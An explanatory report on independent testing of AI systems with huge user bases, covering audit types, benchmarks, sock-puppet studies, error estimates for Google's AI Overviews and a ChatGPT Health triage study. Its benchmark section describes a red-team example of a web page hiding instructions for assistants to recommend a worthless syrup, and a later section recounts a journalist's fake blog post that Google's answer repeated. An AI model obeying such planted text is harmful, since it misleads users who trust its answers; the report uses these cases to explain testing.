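# Independent testing of AI systems used by hundreds of millions of people

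## What is external evaluation of a widely used AI system?

External evaluation of an AI system is testing by people who neither built the system nor work for the company that runs it. The systems discussed here are learned, meaning that their behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data and only partly from rules that engineers wrote. Even the engineers who trained such a system usually cannot work out from its code how it will respond to a particular input, so they have to try the input and see. A handful of companies now run learned systems for hundreds of millions or billions of people, and the case for external evaluation is that people outside those companies should test the systems too.

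The products fall roughly into four groups. Search engines rank web pages and now write a summary above the results. Social media feeds run on recommender systems, which choose and order the posts, videos or products each user sees. Advertising systems choose which of the people an advertiser is willing to reach will see the advert. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in ordinary language and carry out tasks.

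Google's AI Overviews, which summarize search results, have over 2.5 billion monthly users, and AI Mode, a more conversational form of its search, has over 1 billion, according to company figures in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). That total includes WhatsApp and Messenger, where people mostly write to each other, so the audience for the Facebook and Instagram feeds must be somewhat smaller. Google's assistant app, Gemini, had reached 1 billion users by late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026); Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) specifies that these are monthly users. OpenAI announced in September that ChatGPT had 1.2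 billion weekly users.

All these numbers come from the companies, and daily counts can't be compared with monthly ones. OpenAI's figure may also count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* traces this problem to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics. The study counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person who had two accounts or cleared their cookies could be counted twice. Nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets a threshold of 45 million users in the EU. Platforms and search engines above it must undergo yearly independent audits and give researchers access to data.

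The four groups increasingly overlap. OpenAI sells adverts inside ChatGPT, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used its advertising platform. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), described AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless search experience". An assistant may therefore contain a search engine and run alongside an advertising system, so testers who say only "we tested ChatGPT" haven't specified which of these they tested.

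### Who tests, and with what access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors into three types by their relation to the organisation under audit. Internal auditors are the organisation's own staff. External auditors are independent parties that the organisation hires, usually under a contract that fixes the scope of the work. Third-party auditors are regulators, journalists and non-profits that take no money from the organisation. The definition of "external" given above is broader and includes both hired and unhired outsiders.

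Outside testers hired by the company are hard to classify, because a test's independence depends not only on who pays but also on who chose the questions and who can block publication of the results. A contractor who tests an assistant before launch, on questions the company chose, and reports only to the company is in practice an extension of its own testing team. An audit firm working under the DSA is also paid by the platform, but it checks the platform against obligations that legislators wrote.

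Third-party assessments of AI systems today mostly rely on public information and on products anyone can use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When a company gives testers more access, it typically does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have much deeper access, and they grade audits at four assurance levels according to how much confidence the findings deserve.

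Researchers describe testers' access to a model as black-box or white-box. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs and see outputs, which Cen and Alur liken to the way most people use Google Search or ChatGPT. White-box access also lets testers inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an output). A company might also offer something in between, such as access to the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. Much black-box research on assistants uses an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model, because a script can then submit thousands of questions without anyone typing them into a chat window.

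Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. It exposes no trade secrets, the same test works on systems with different internals, and whatever the auditor observes is undeniably the system's behaviour. They concede that an auditor cannot learn from input-output pairs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

### Benchmark, stress test, red team, audit

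People use these words loosely, and one headline may use two of them for the same exercise. To see how they differ, suppose a parent asks an assistant how much of a common fever medicine a two-year-old can take.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule. For example, it might contain 1,000 dosing questions with answers that pharmacists have agreed on. The result is an average, such as 97% correct. Because every system faces the same questions, buyers and journalists can compare scores. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) calls these scores "a central currency in model releases". The existing benchmarks used in the paper cover areas such as school mathematics, social bias and sycophancy (the tendency to side with users whatever they have done).

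An average score is a poor measure of rare failures. Suppose the assistant answers all 1,000 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of what parents ask, this result shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Wang and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic at billions of prompts a day. At that scale, one dangerous error per million prompts would mean thousands of dangerous answers a day, and the 1,000-question benchmark would almost certainly miss the problem.

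In a stress test, the tester looks for those errors by trying inputs likely to make the system fail, rather than a representative sample. The tester might give the child's weight in pounds when the leaflet uses kilograms, misspell a brand name, or pose as a parent who mentions in passing that the child has already had a cold remedy with the same ingredient. Ten bad answers found this way show that the failures exist and what triggers them. They don't show how often real parents encounter the failures, because the tester chose the inputs for being difficult, but readers of a stress test report can easily miss this.

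In a red-team exercise (the term comes from military and computer security), the testers play an opponent. One of them might publish a web page with hidden instructions for any assistant that reads it to recommend a worthless herbal syrup, then ask the fever question and check whether the assistant recommends the syrup. Red-teaming is in effect a stress test with an adversary, whereas a parent who misspells a brand name isn't trying to make the system fail.

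An audit checks a system or a company against a stated question, claim or standard and reports the result. Suppose a company claims that its assistant tells parents of children under three to consult a pharmacist or doctor at least 95% of the time. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit like this as a hypothesis test, which they compare to a trial. The auditor presumes that the claim is true, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. The auditor asks the assistant 400 suitable questions. If the claim holds, about 380 answers should contain the advice, give or take four or five. If only 360 do, the auditor has strong grounds to reject the claim, because a shortfall that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten thousand such audits. The auditor chooses how small that chance must be before rejecting a claim, and this choice determines how often an honest company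 will be falsely accused.

An audit can overlap with the other three, for example by using a benchmark or a red team. It counts as an audit because it states what it checks and ends with a report. Academic usage is a bit wider. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as any empirical study that investigates a public system for potentially harmful behaviour, even if the company has made no prior claim. Bandy still excluded 13 papers because the system did not face the public, including a simulation of hypothetical recommender systems, and nine more because they studied how people perceive an algorithm rather than what it does.

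### What lies between the question and the answer

In everyday speech "the AI" is one thing. Testers have to separate the model, which is the trained network alone, from the deployed system, which is the whole product people use. The parent's question passes through roughly these stages:

1. The chat interface sends the question to the company's servers, along with signals about the account and the browser.
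2. Routing software picks which model, or which version of it, will handle the request.
3. The company puts hidden instructions, known as the system prompt, in front of the question. These may cover tone, or how to handle medical topics.
4. Memory and personalisation features can add facts from earlier chats, such as the child's age.
5. Retrieval and other tools can fetch material, for instance from a web search, and add it to the text the model receives.
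6. The model generates an answer, under settings that control how much randomness goes into it and how long it reasons first.
7. Safety filters may block or replace the answer.
8. Post-processing adds formatting and links, and the interface displays the result.

The order is approximate (a model may start a web search halfway through an answer), and the companies do not publish the full sequence. A plain API request skips several of the stages. For example, it has no hidden system prompt by default, so a researcher who asks the fever question through the API is testing something close to the bare model rather than the product the parent uses.

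Wang and colleagues sent identical questions by both routes but, as outsiders, could control the layers only partly. They switched off memory and chat history. They also disabled web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude, but Gemini offered no such switch, so they prefaced each question with a request not to search. To limit differences in routing, they used the same network and subscription level throughout, but they could not tell whether a company was quietly testing different versions on different accounts.

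A user's subscription affects what they get. Wang and colleagues used only paid accounts, on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan and the Pro plans for Claude and Google's AI. But going by the figures in Faisal (2026), *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, and OpenAI shows adverts only on the Free and Go plans. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other tiers may behave differently.

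Because the company controls all these stages, it could in principle treat an auditor's account more carefully than a parent's. Showing auditors a better-behaved system or better data than users get is called fairwashing.

### From letting agents to chatbots

Much of this work uses a method older than the internet platforms. In a paired-tester study of housing discrimination, an organisation sends two people to ask the same letting agent about the same flat. The two are matched on income, occupation and manner but differ in race. If the agent offers the white tester a viewing and tells the Black tester that the flat has gone, that may be chance, but the same gap across hundreds of pairs is very hard to explain without discrimination. Hiring studies use matched written applications under different names. Fair-housing groups and government agencies in the United States have used paired testers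 since at least the 1970s, and social scientists call this kind of research an audit study. It is a form of black-box testing, because the tester doesn't need to see the agent's files or know what the agent is thinking.

In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the idea to internet platforms. Their paper, which Bandy calls the first methodological overview of algorithm auditing, describes designs that range from reading a platform's code to paying its users to run tests. The closest equivalent of a paired tester is a sock puppet account, which a researcher or a program runs in imitation of a user to record what the system shows. For example, a researcher might set up two accounts that differ only in the gender on the profile and compare the job adverts each receives. Unlike a letting agent, who meets each tester once, a feed adapts to every click, so the two accounts must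 also behave identically throughout the test.

By 2021 Bandy had found 62 published audits of public systems. Search engines accounted for 25 of them, advertising for 12 and recommender systems for eight. The subject had also widened beyond its origins. Of the 62 studies, 21 dealt mainly with discrimination, while 29 dealt with what Bandy calls distortion, such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets. Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok had received little attention.

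Wang and colleagues place their study of AI assistants in the tradition of Sandvig's paper, alongside earlier audits of Amazon's customer-service chatbot and of Google's AI Overviews on baby care and pregnancy. Their design is a paired test in which only the access route differs. Because an assistant may answer the same question differently an hour later, either by chance or because the company has updated it, they asked every question five times, each in a fresh chat. They also held all the parallel sessions until every one was ready, so that the paired questions went out within seconds of each other. To do this they automated a web browser, which a platform's terms of service may forbid. Brundage and colleagues, among others, therefore call for safe harbours, which are promises, in a contract or in law, not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith.

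## Why should outsiders test systems that companies already test?

Companies test their own products, with more staff, more money and far better access than any outsider has. The case for external evaluation therefore has to show that company testing leaves something out. It usually combines four claims:

1. With hundreds of millions of users, even a small failure rate harms many people.
2. Failures are correlated, because everyone uses the same system.
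3. Companies have reasons to look less hard for failures than the public would like, and to publish less of what they find.
4. Outsiders know languages, professions and situations that a company's staff don't.

The case for outside testers depends on the company's incentives and the gaps in its knowledge. Scale and correlation are reasons to test thoroughly, but a company could respond to both by hiring more testers of its own.

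### How many people does a small failure rate affect?

In April 2026 The New York Times published an estimate of how often Google's AI Overviews are wrong. At the newspaper's request, the AI start-up Oumi searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the newspaper's report, the overviews were right 85% of the time in October, when Google used its Gemini 2 model for the most complex questions, and 91% of the time in February, after the switch to Gemini 3.

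*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews. A program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and converted it to text. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the overview with the benchmark's reference answer, and an Oumi model checked whether the cited passages supported each claim.

Google handles over five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, according to its marketing site, Think with Google. If half of them show an AI overview and 9% of the overviews are wrong, Google gives about 26 million wrong answers an hour. The Times put the figure at "tens of millions". Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a figure of up to 225 billion a year, which is about the same rate.

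The assumption that half of searches show an overview is a guess, and two studies have since measured the share. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found overviews on 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches run through an automated browser in March and April. The share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Just over half of the searches were about sport, so the sample is hardly typical. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) found overviews on about 42% of the searches that about 1,000 American volunteers made on their own desktop computers. TechSpot reported more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, which requires an overview on every search and an error rate rounded up to 10%.

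| Share of searches with an overview | Where the share comes from | Wrong answers an hour if 9% are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, trending searches | 7 million | 0.8 million |
| 42% | Agarwal and Sen, volunteers' own searches | 22 million | 2.4 million |
| 50% | Assumption | 26 million | 2.9 million |
| 100% | Implied by TechSpot's figure | 51 million | 5.7 million |

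The error rate is harder to defend. Webb's breakdown for Gemini 3 covers only 1,609 of the 4,326 questions, because Oumi kept only overviews whose citations all pointed to a passage it could find on the page. Excluding almost two thirds of the questions could bias the error rate, since the excluded overviews may be more or less accurate than the others. The sampling error is small, with a 95% margin of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with under one point for 4,326 graded answers. Webb could compare Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 on the same questions in only 158 cases, where accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight answers.

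SimpleQA questions don't represent typical searches well. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI's annotators wrote them. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and had to be answerable by the end of 2023. The annotator then read the answers of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one model had got it wrong. A second annotator answered the question independently, and OpenAI dropped it if the two annotators disagreed. One question in the final set is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

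A Google spokesman, Ned Adriance, said that the study had "serious holes" and did not reflect what people search for. Google's researchers had made part of this case in September 2025, shortly before Oumi's first round of searches. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded and found wrong reference answers. Wei and colleagues themselves put the benchmark's error rate at around 3%. If an overview loses a point whenever the reference answer is wrong, errors in the benchmark could account for as much as a third of the 9%. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version. That addresses the wrong answers, but Google picked its version from the same set, so the comparison doesn't address the odd questions.

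Google also objected that one AI had graded another. The objection is weak when the grader only has to judge whether an answer is right or wrong, because comparing a short answer with a reference answer is easy. Wei and colleagues checked 300 grades from a similar automatic grader and disagreed with two.

The error rate for ordinary searches could be higher or lower than 9%. OpenAI selected the questions for difficulty, but they were difficult for models answering from memory, and an overview can look things up. The selection also left out kinds of question on which overviews may do worse, such as recent news and requests for advice. The Times report opens with a Toronto man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview stated that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a news headline about it. SimpleQA could not have contained that question,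 since Hogan was alive in 2023. Google could get a better figure by grading a random sample from its own logs.

Even if the error rate were 1% instead of 9%, and overviews appeared in only the lowest measured share of searches, Google would still give about 800,000 wrong answers an hour.

A count of errors or users doesn't measure how serious the errors are. One of the errors in the Times report was that Bob Marley's house became a museum in 1987, when the right year is 1986. Suppose there are 22 million errors an hour. If one in 10,000 leads somebody to do something harmful, 2,200 people an hour come to harm; if one in 10 million does, about two. No outside test has measured that fraction. Errors may also be rarer where they matter most. Xu and colleagues checked the claims in overviews against the pages they cited, and support was highest in health, at 94.8% against an average of 89%, though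 they had only 74 health overviews. Overviews add harm only to the extent that they leave people worse off than the ordinary search results would, and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in those results.

### What company logs can show

Companies can measure severity much better than outsiders, because they can see what people ask. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated from its own logs that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these were about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

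No outsider could have produced those figures. A tester can write to ChatGPT as a suicidal user would and judge the reply, but cannot count how many real users write such messages. Similarly, Ortiz (2026), in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, quotes the Carnegie Mellon researcher Maarten Sap, who worries that overviews will endanger people with wrong health information but finds this hard to study without knowing what people type into Google.

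This is a serious objection to relying on outsiders, but they are still needed. OpenAI's estimates count people in distress but don't measure how often ChatGPT made the distress worse or better. OpenAI also decided what counted as a sign of psychosis and ran the classifier used to find it, and it warned that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement can shift the figures a lot. Outsiders can't check any of this without access to the conversations, but they can test how ChatGPT responds to a person in crisis, and OpenAI's estimates are a reason to prioritize that test.

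### Everyone asks the same system

Suppose pharmacists each give a wrong answer to one question in 100, and their mistakes are independent. A parent who doubts one pharmacist's advice can ask another, and the chance that both are wrong is about one in 10,000. If all the parents instead ask one AI assistant with the same error rate, the average number of wrong answers doesn't change, but the errors fall on the same questions for everybody, and asking again is much less likely to help.

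When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice that lets a single disease destroy a whole crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can do damage even when nothing goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm must take the runner-up from a list whose mistakes have already affected the first hire, whereas if both rank the candidates themselves, the second firm has its own independent ranking.

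The theorem requires that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on each list is still better on average than the second name on that list. It also requires that a firm choosing second does better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the human rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever its rival does, even though the two hires would be better on average if neither firm used it. The paradox disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking gives the firms the two best people.

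This result doesn't apply to search engines or assistants. The harm in the model comes from competition for scarce candidates, but a million parents can use the same correct dose without depriving each other of anything. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much welfare a hiring market of this kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare".

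However, particular people can do very badly even when overall welfare holds up. If five employers each independently reject a fifth of applicants, all five will reject about three applicants in 10,000. If they share one algorithm and one cut-off, all five will reject 2,000 in 10,000. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) measures this effect by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the systems failed independently. In its experiments, systems that shared training data failed the same people more often. This applies to a product with a billion users. Somebody whose dialect an assistant misreads will probably have the same trouble tomorrow, and in any other app built on the same model.

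An AI system tends to make the same mistake for everyone who asks the same question. This makes testing more valuable, because one test can reveal a failure that the company can then correct for all of them. Finding the weak spots of 100 pharmacists, by contrast, would take 100 separate tests. But Google can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart, so a single try may miss a failure that many users will encounter.

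### Do companies look hard enough, and tell?

Companies have reasons not to look too hard for failures in their own systems. Searching costs money, and a company that finds a problem must either fix it, which may be expensive, or leave it and risk a court learning that it knew. But outsiders have little direct evidence of how hard companies look, and some of that evidence favours the companies. Xu and colleagues interpret the good results for health, politics and science as a sign of deliberate investment by Google. OpenAI searched its own logs for suicidal users and published an uncomfortable number, although it did so in an announcement about how much its newer model had improved.

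There is better evidence on what companies publish. Google says in its documentation that its AI overviews generally don't hallucinate the way other AI products might. It has also reported that Gemini 3, working without search, gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own test, and it says that overviews are more accurate than that. But the data scientist David Bader told Ortiz that Google disputed Oumi's figures without publishing comprehensive, independently verified figures of its own. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in overviews. Some of those failures occurred because the researchers skipped social media pages and read weather pages after the forecast had changed. Even if every skipped page had supported the claim it was cited for, about 5% of claims would still be unsupported.

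Liability is one pressure on companies to prevent false answers, but it can miss harms that outside testing might catch. A German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews, as Bonk (2026) reported in June in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*. By October, two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026), which discusses answers that combine true facts about different people or companies into a false statement about one of them. Liability works well in such cases because the answer names the victim, who can take a screenshot. But someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine because of an AI answer may never make the connection, and if they do, the answer may have changed by the time they see a lawyer. When an error does only a little harm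 to each of millions of people, none of them has enough reason to sue.

Competition has a similar problem, because users have to notice quality before they can reward it. Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to remove AI Overviews from the search pages of randomly chosen volunteers for two weeks. Those volunteers rated the ease of finding information and the quality of the results about the same as volunteers who still had overviews. If people don't notice when the overviews vanish, they seem unlikely to switch search engines because the error rate rose from 5% to 9%. Companies do compete on published scores, and Google told Ortiz that its models "lead the industry in accuracy", but this kind of competition works only if someone the public trusts measures the accuracy. Lawsuits, too, often need someone to have found the fault first. Liability and competition therefore depend partly on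 outside tests, which makes such tests less of an alternative to them than the objection assumes.

Outsiders, including the auditors whom companies pay, have interests of their own. Oumi sells tools for building AI models, and Webb invites readers to try them in an account of the study. The title calls half of AI Overviews untrustworthy, but that half includes correct answers in which the cited passage doesn't support a single side detail. Oumi found no support for a third of all claims, three times the share that Xu and colleagues report. The two studies used different questions, and Oumi compared claims with the short passages that Google had highlighted, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of the cited pages. Readers who saw only one of these headlines would form a very different idea of Google's reliability depending on which one they saw.

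Flawed or badly reported tests can mislead the public, and TechSpot's figure of 57 million probably reached many people who never saw a correction. But the mistakes could be found. Oumi named its benchmark and described its procedure, Google publicly criticized both, and other researchers measured the share of searches that the headline writers had guessed. Xu and colleagues released their code and data, so anyone who doubts the 11% figure can recalculate it. Google's internal accuracy figures have had no such scrutiny.

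### Who thinks of the question?

Outsiders can use knowledge from their own work to find flaws in AI systems. Lily Ray, who works in search marketing, noticed that a person could get Google to treat them as an expert by writing a blog post that said they were one. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist, tested this by publishing a post that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota championship he had made up. A day later, Google's answer repeated the ranking and cited his victory.

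Google replied that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". But a stress test can use unrealistic searches to expose a real weakness, because a seller of worthless supplements could use the same trick on searches that people do make. Google's objection would be fair for a benchmark, which should resemble real use. Ray saw the weakness because her job is to understand how pages get into Google's answers.

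Other outsiders start from a group of users or a subject. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, assessed the AI features of Google Search for under-18s and noted that Google offers them all the same search experience, whether they are 7 or 17. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) examines searches such as "15-minute cities", a town-planning idea that has attracted conspiracy theories. Broadcasters have tested assistants on news, and doctors have tested them on health.

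Outside testers may catch errors that a company's staff and logs miss. The largest companies probably employ specialists such as search marketers, child psychologists and media scholars, but none employs people with experience of every trade, illness and dialect among a billion people. Although a company's logs cover more situations than any group of outsiders could list, they rarely show whether an answer was right or what the person did next. A nurse who reads a plausible reply about wound care may spot an error that neither the user nor the company's classifier would notice.

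Outsiders have so far used this advantage unevenly. The largest public tests of AI Overviews are as narrow as critics expect the companies' own tests to be. SimpleQA is in English, Xu and colleagues searched from a data centre in Virginia, and Agarwal and Sen recruited only Americans. A Swahili speaker would learn almost nothing from these tests about how reliable the overviews are.

Xu and colleagues write that getting a 40-day snapshot of one product in one country took substantial engineering, and they ask Google for an API designed for audits or an agreement to share data. Until companies provide such access, researchers have to type questions into the same box as everyone else. Sap thinks this is a good way to test and "unfortunately, the only option we have".

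## How can outsiders test a system without the company's help?

Researchers can read whatever code a company has published, ask its users what they have seen, or use the product themselves and record what happens. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) sorts these approaches into five designs: code audits, user surveys, scraping, sock puppet accounts and crowdsourcing. Researchers have since added browser extensions that change what consenting users see. The designs differ mainly in how much the researcher controls, and a researcher who can't control the inputs will struggle to work out what caused an output.

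### Code, surveys and scraping

In a code audit, the researcher reads the program. Outsiders can do this only if the company has published its code, and even then reading it may not reveal how the system behaves. Sandvig and colleagues point out that nobody will find a line instructing the program to discriminate against users who aren't white. Reddit had published most of its ranking code by 2014, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did, and investigators had to feed data into the code and look at the output. Reading the code of a learned system reveals even less, because the behaviour depends on the trained weights and, in a feed, on each user's history. Code is most useful for finding out what a system takes into account. For example, researchers can see from published code that it boosts posts from paying subscribers without running an experiment,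 provided the company runs the code it published. Bandy found that researchers had made little use of code audits, even though a growing number of influential algorithms are open source.

Surveying users doesn't interfere with the platform, but it relies on their memories. In other fields, researchers who compared people's reports with their actual behavior found error rates as high as 50%. Even accurate answers don't show what causes a difference between users. If poorer users report worse search results, the search engine may be treating them differently, or they may be searching for different things. Surveys are better suited to questions that only users can answer, such as whether they acted on a result.

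In a scraping audit, a script sends a platform many requests and saves the responses. A journalist at The Atlantic scraped Netflix and counted 76,897 "micro-genres", among them "Critically-acclaimed Emotional Underdog Movies". Scraping gives a good picture of what a platform shows a new user. Because the script has no history of use, it can't reveal what the platform shows a 15-year-old after six months of daily use.

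### A sock puppet study from start to finish

With sock puppet accounts, the researcher can give the platform different users to respond to. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, wanted to know whether TikTok arranges the comments under a video differently for left-leaning and right-leaning Americans. They proceeded as follows:

1. They created 25 accounts that posed as users aged 22 to 25. Ten were to become left-leaning and ten right-leaning. The other five, the control group, had no viewing history.
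2. A program trained the 20 partisan accounts. Each day for three days, it searched for five channels on the account's assigned side, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watched ten videos from each. In a pilot, accounts that watched partisan videos without searching for them had not changed their feeds enough.
3. The researchers checked whether TikTok had got the message. They requested recommendations for each account without playing any videos, since playing them might have altered the feed, and labelled about 60 videos per account by hand. An account passed if more than 35% of its videos were political and more of them matched its assigned side than the other. After up to two extra days of training for the stragglers, 17 of the 20 had passed.
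4. These 17 accounts and the five controls opened the same 65 election videos. The videos came from politically neutral channels and had plenty of comments from both sides. A script recorded the first 50 comments each account saw, in order.
5. The researchers compared the lists for every pair of accounts.

The comparison has to allow for the fact that two left-leaning accounts may also see different lists, for reasons that have nothing to do with politics. For each pair, Yan and Wu counted the edits needed to turn one account's top ten comments into the other's. They then ranked the pairs from most alike to most different and calculated

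R = (r_B − r_W) / (N(N − 1)/4)

where r_B is the average rank of pairs from different groups, r_W is the average rank of pairs from the same group, and N is the number of accounts. R is 1 if every pair from different groups differs more than every pair from the same group, and close to 0 if the group makes no difference. To see how large R gets by luck, they shuffled the lists at random 1,000 times. The accounts turned out to see nearly the same comments, but on more than a quarter of the videos their order differed noticeably by group.

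The control accounts help show which side's order TikTok is adjusting, which comparing left-leaning with right-leaning accounts can't do alone. If only the right-leaning accounts differ from the controls, TikTok is probably adjusting the order for them and giving the left-leaning accounts the default.

Yan and Wu acknowledge that 65 videos can't show how common the effect is across TikTok. Their accounts also never followed anyone or liked anything. Both actions probably strengthen personalisation, so Yan and Wu may have underestimated it. But they also dropped the three accounts that TikTok had failed to recognise as partisan, so their result applies to users whose politics TikTok has already recognised, and these users may be a minority.

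A study of this kind is reliable only if its accounts are well matched. Platforms can guess a user's location from the internet connection, so *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used American residential internet addresses and matched each account's language and time zone to them. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran its programs on machines inside the country and used each sock puppet only once, so that one test couldn't influence the next. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) paired accounts aged 16 to 17 with accounts aged 20 to 21. Because feeds change with the news, it ran both accounts in a pair at the same time, for an hour a day.

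Two accounts trained the same way can still develop different feeds by chance. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes how to avoid this by training one TikTok account and then cloning it. Because the copies have the same history, a researcher can press "Not Interested" on one, leave the other alone, and more confidently attribute a lasting difference to the button.

Sock puppets can also affect real users, and Bandy calls those that do "carrier puppets." A sock puppet that likes a video makes it look more popular to everyone, which is one reason Yan and Wu's accounts only searched and watched.

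### Studies with real users

A few days of training can't reproduce the years of history in a real account. Sandvig and colleagues considered crowdsourcing the most promising of their designs, in which researchers pay people or recruit volunteers to run set searches and save the results. Customers of the travel site Priceline had already built an informal version on a site called BiddingForTravel, where they posted their hotel bids and whether Priceline had accepted them. From these posts, some customers concluded that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as guidance was probably false.

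Users can also donate records of what they have seen. Yan and Wu cite a study by Zannettou and colleagues that used data from 347 TikTok users. Donated data show what real people encountered, but those people chose what to watch, so it is hard to separate the algorithm's influence from their own taste. Volunteers may also differ from typical users, and they can withhold records that embarrass them.

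Researchers can use a browser extension to change a feed and determine what effects it causes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes one built for X. When a volunteer loads the feed, X's server sends 35 posts, including five adverts. The extension intercepts them, a language model scores the political posts for hostility, and the extension displays the posts in an order that depends on the volunteer's assigned group.

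*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people either to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that a classifier rated highly for qualities such as compassion and curiosity. Another added news from credible sources with a range of political views. Random assignment let the researchers attribute later differences in attitudes to the feeds, within the limits of sampling error. Sock puppets can't provide this evidence because they have no attitudes to change. The researchers found a small reduction in hostility between supporters of the two parties.

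The extension worked only in desktop browsers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 55% qualified for the final analysis by keeping it for at least a week and completing a survey. Democrats and people who leaned Democratic made up 62% of them. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, so the comparison between groups is probably sound, but the participants don't represent Americans in general. The participants' friends and the accounts they followed also kept posting as before. If Facebook itself adopted one of these rankings, people would adapt what they posted, and the researchers expect the effect would then be larger.

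### One patient in sixteen versions

Testers can control an assistant more tightly than a feed, because they can open a new chat and choose every word of the question. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used this control in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* to test the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 30 medical scenarios and made two versions of each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results, for a total of 60 short patient descriptions. Three physicians independently judged how urgently each patient needed care, on a four-level scale from staying at home to going straight to the emergency department.

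The researchers then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something like insurance or transport made it hard to see a doctor. Each detail had two settings, which made 16 combinations, and 60 descriptions in 16 combinations made 960 responses. Statisticians call this a factorial design. Its main advantage is that every response counts in all four comparisons. For example, half the responses are about men and half about women, and both halves have the same mix of illnesses and other details, so none of these can explain a difference between the halves.

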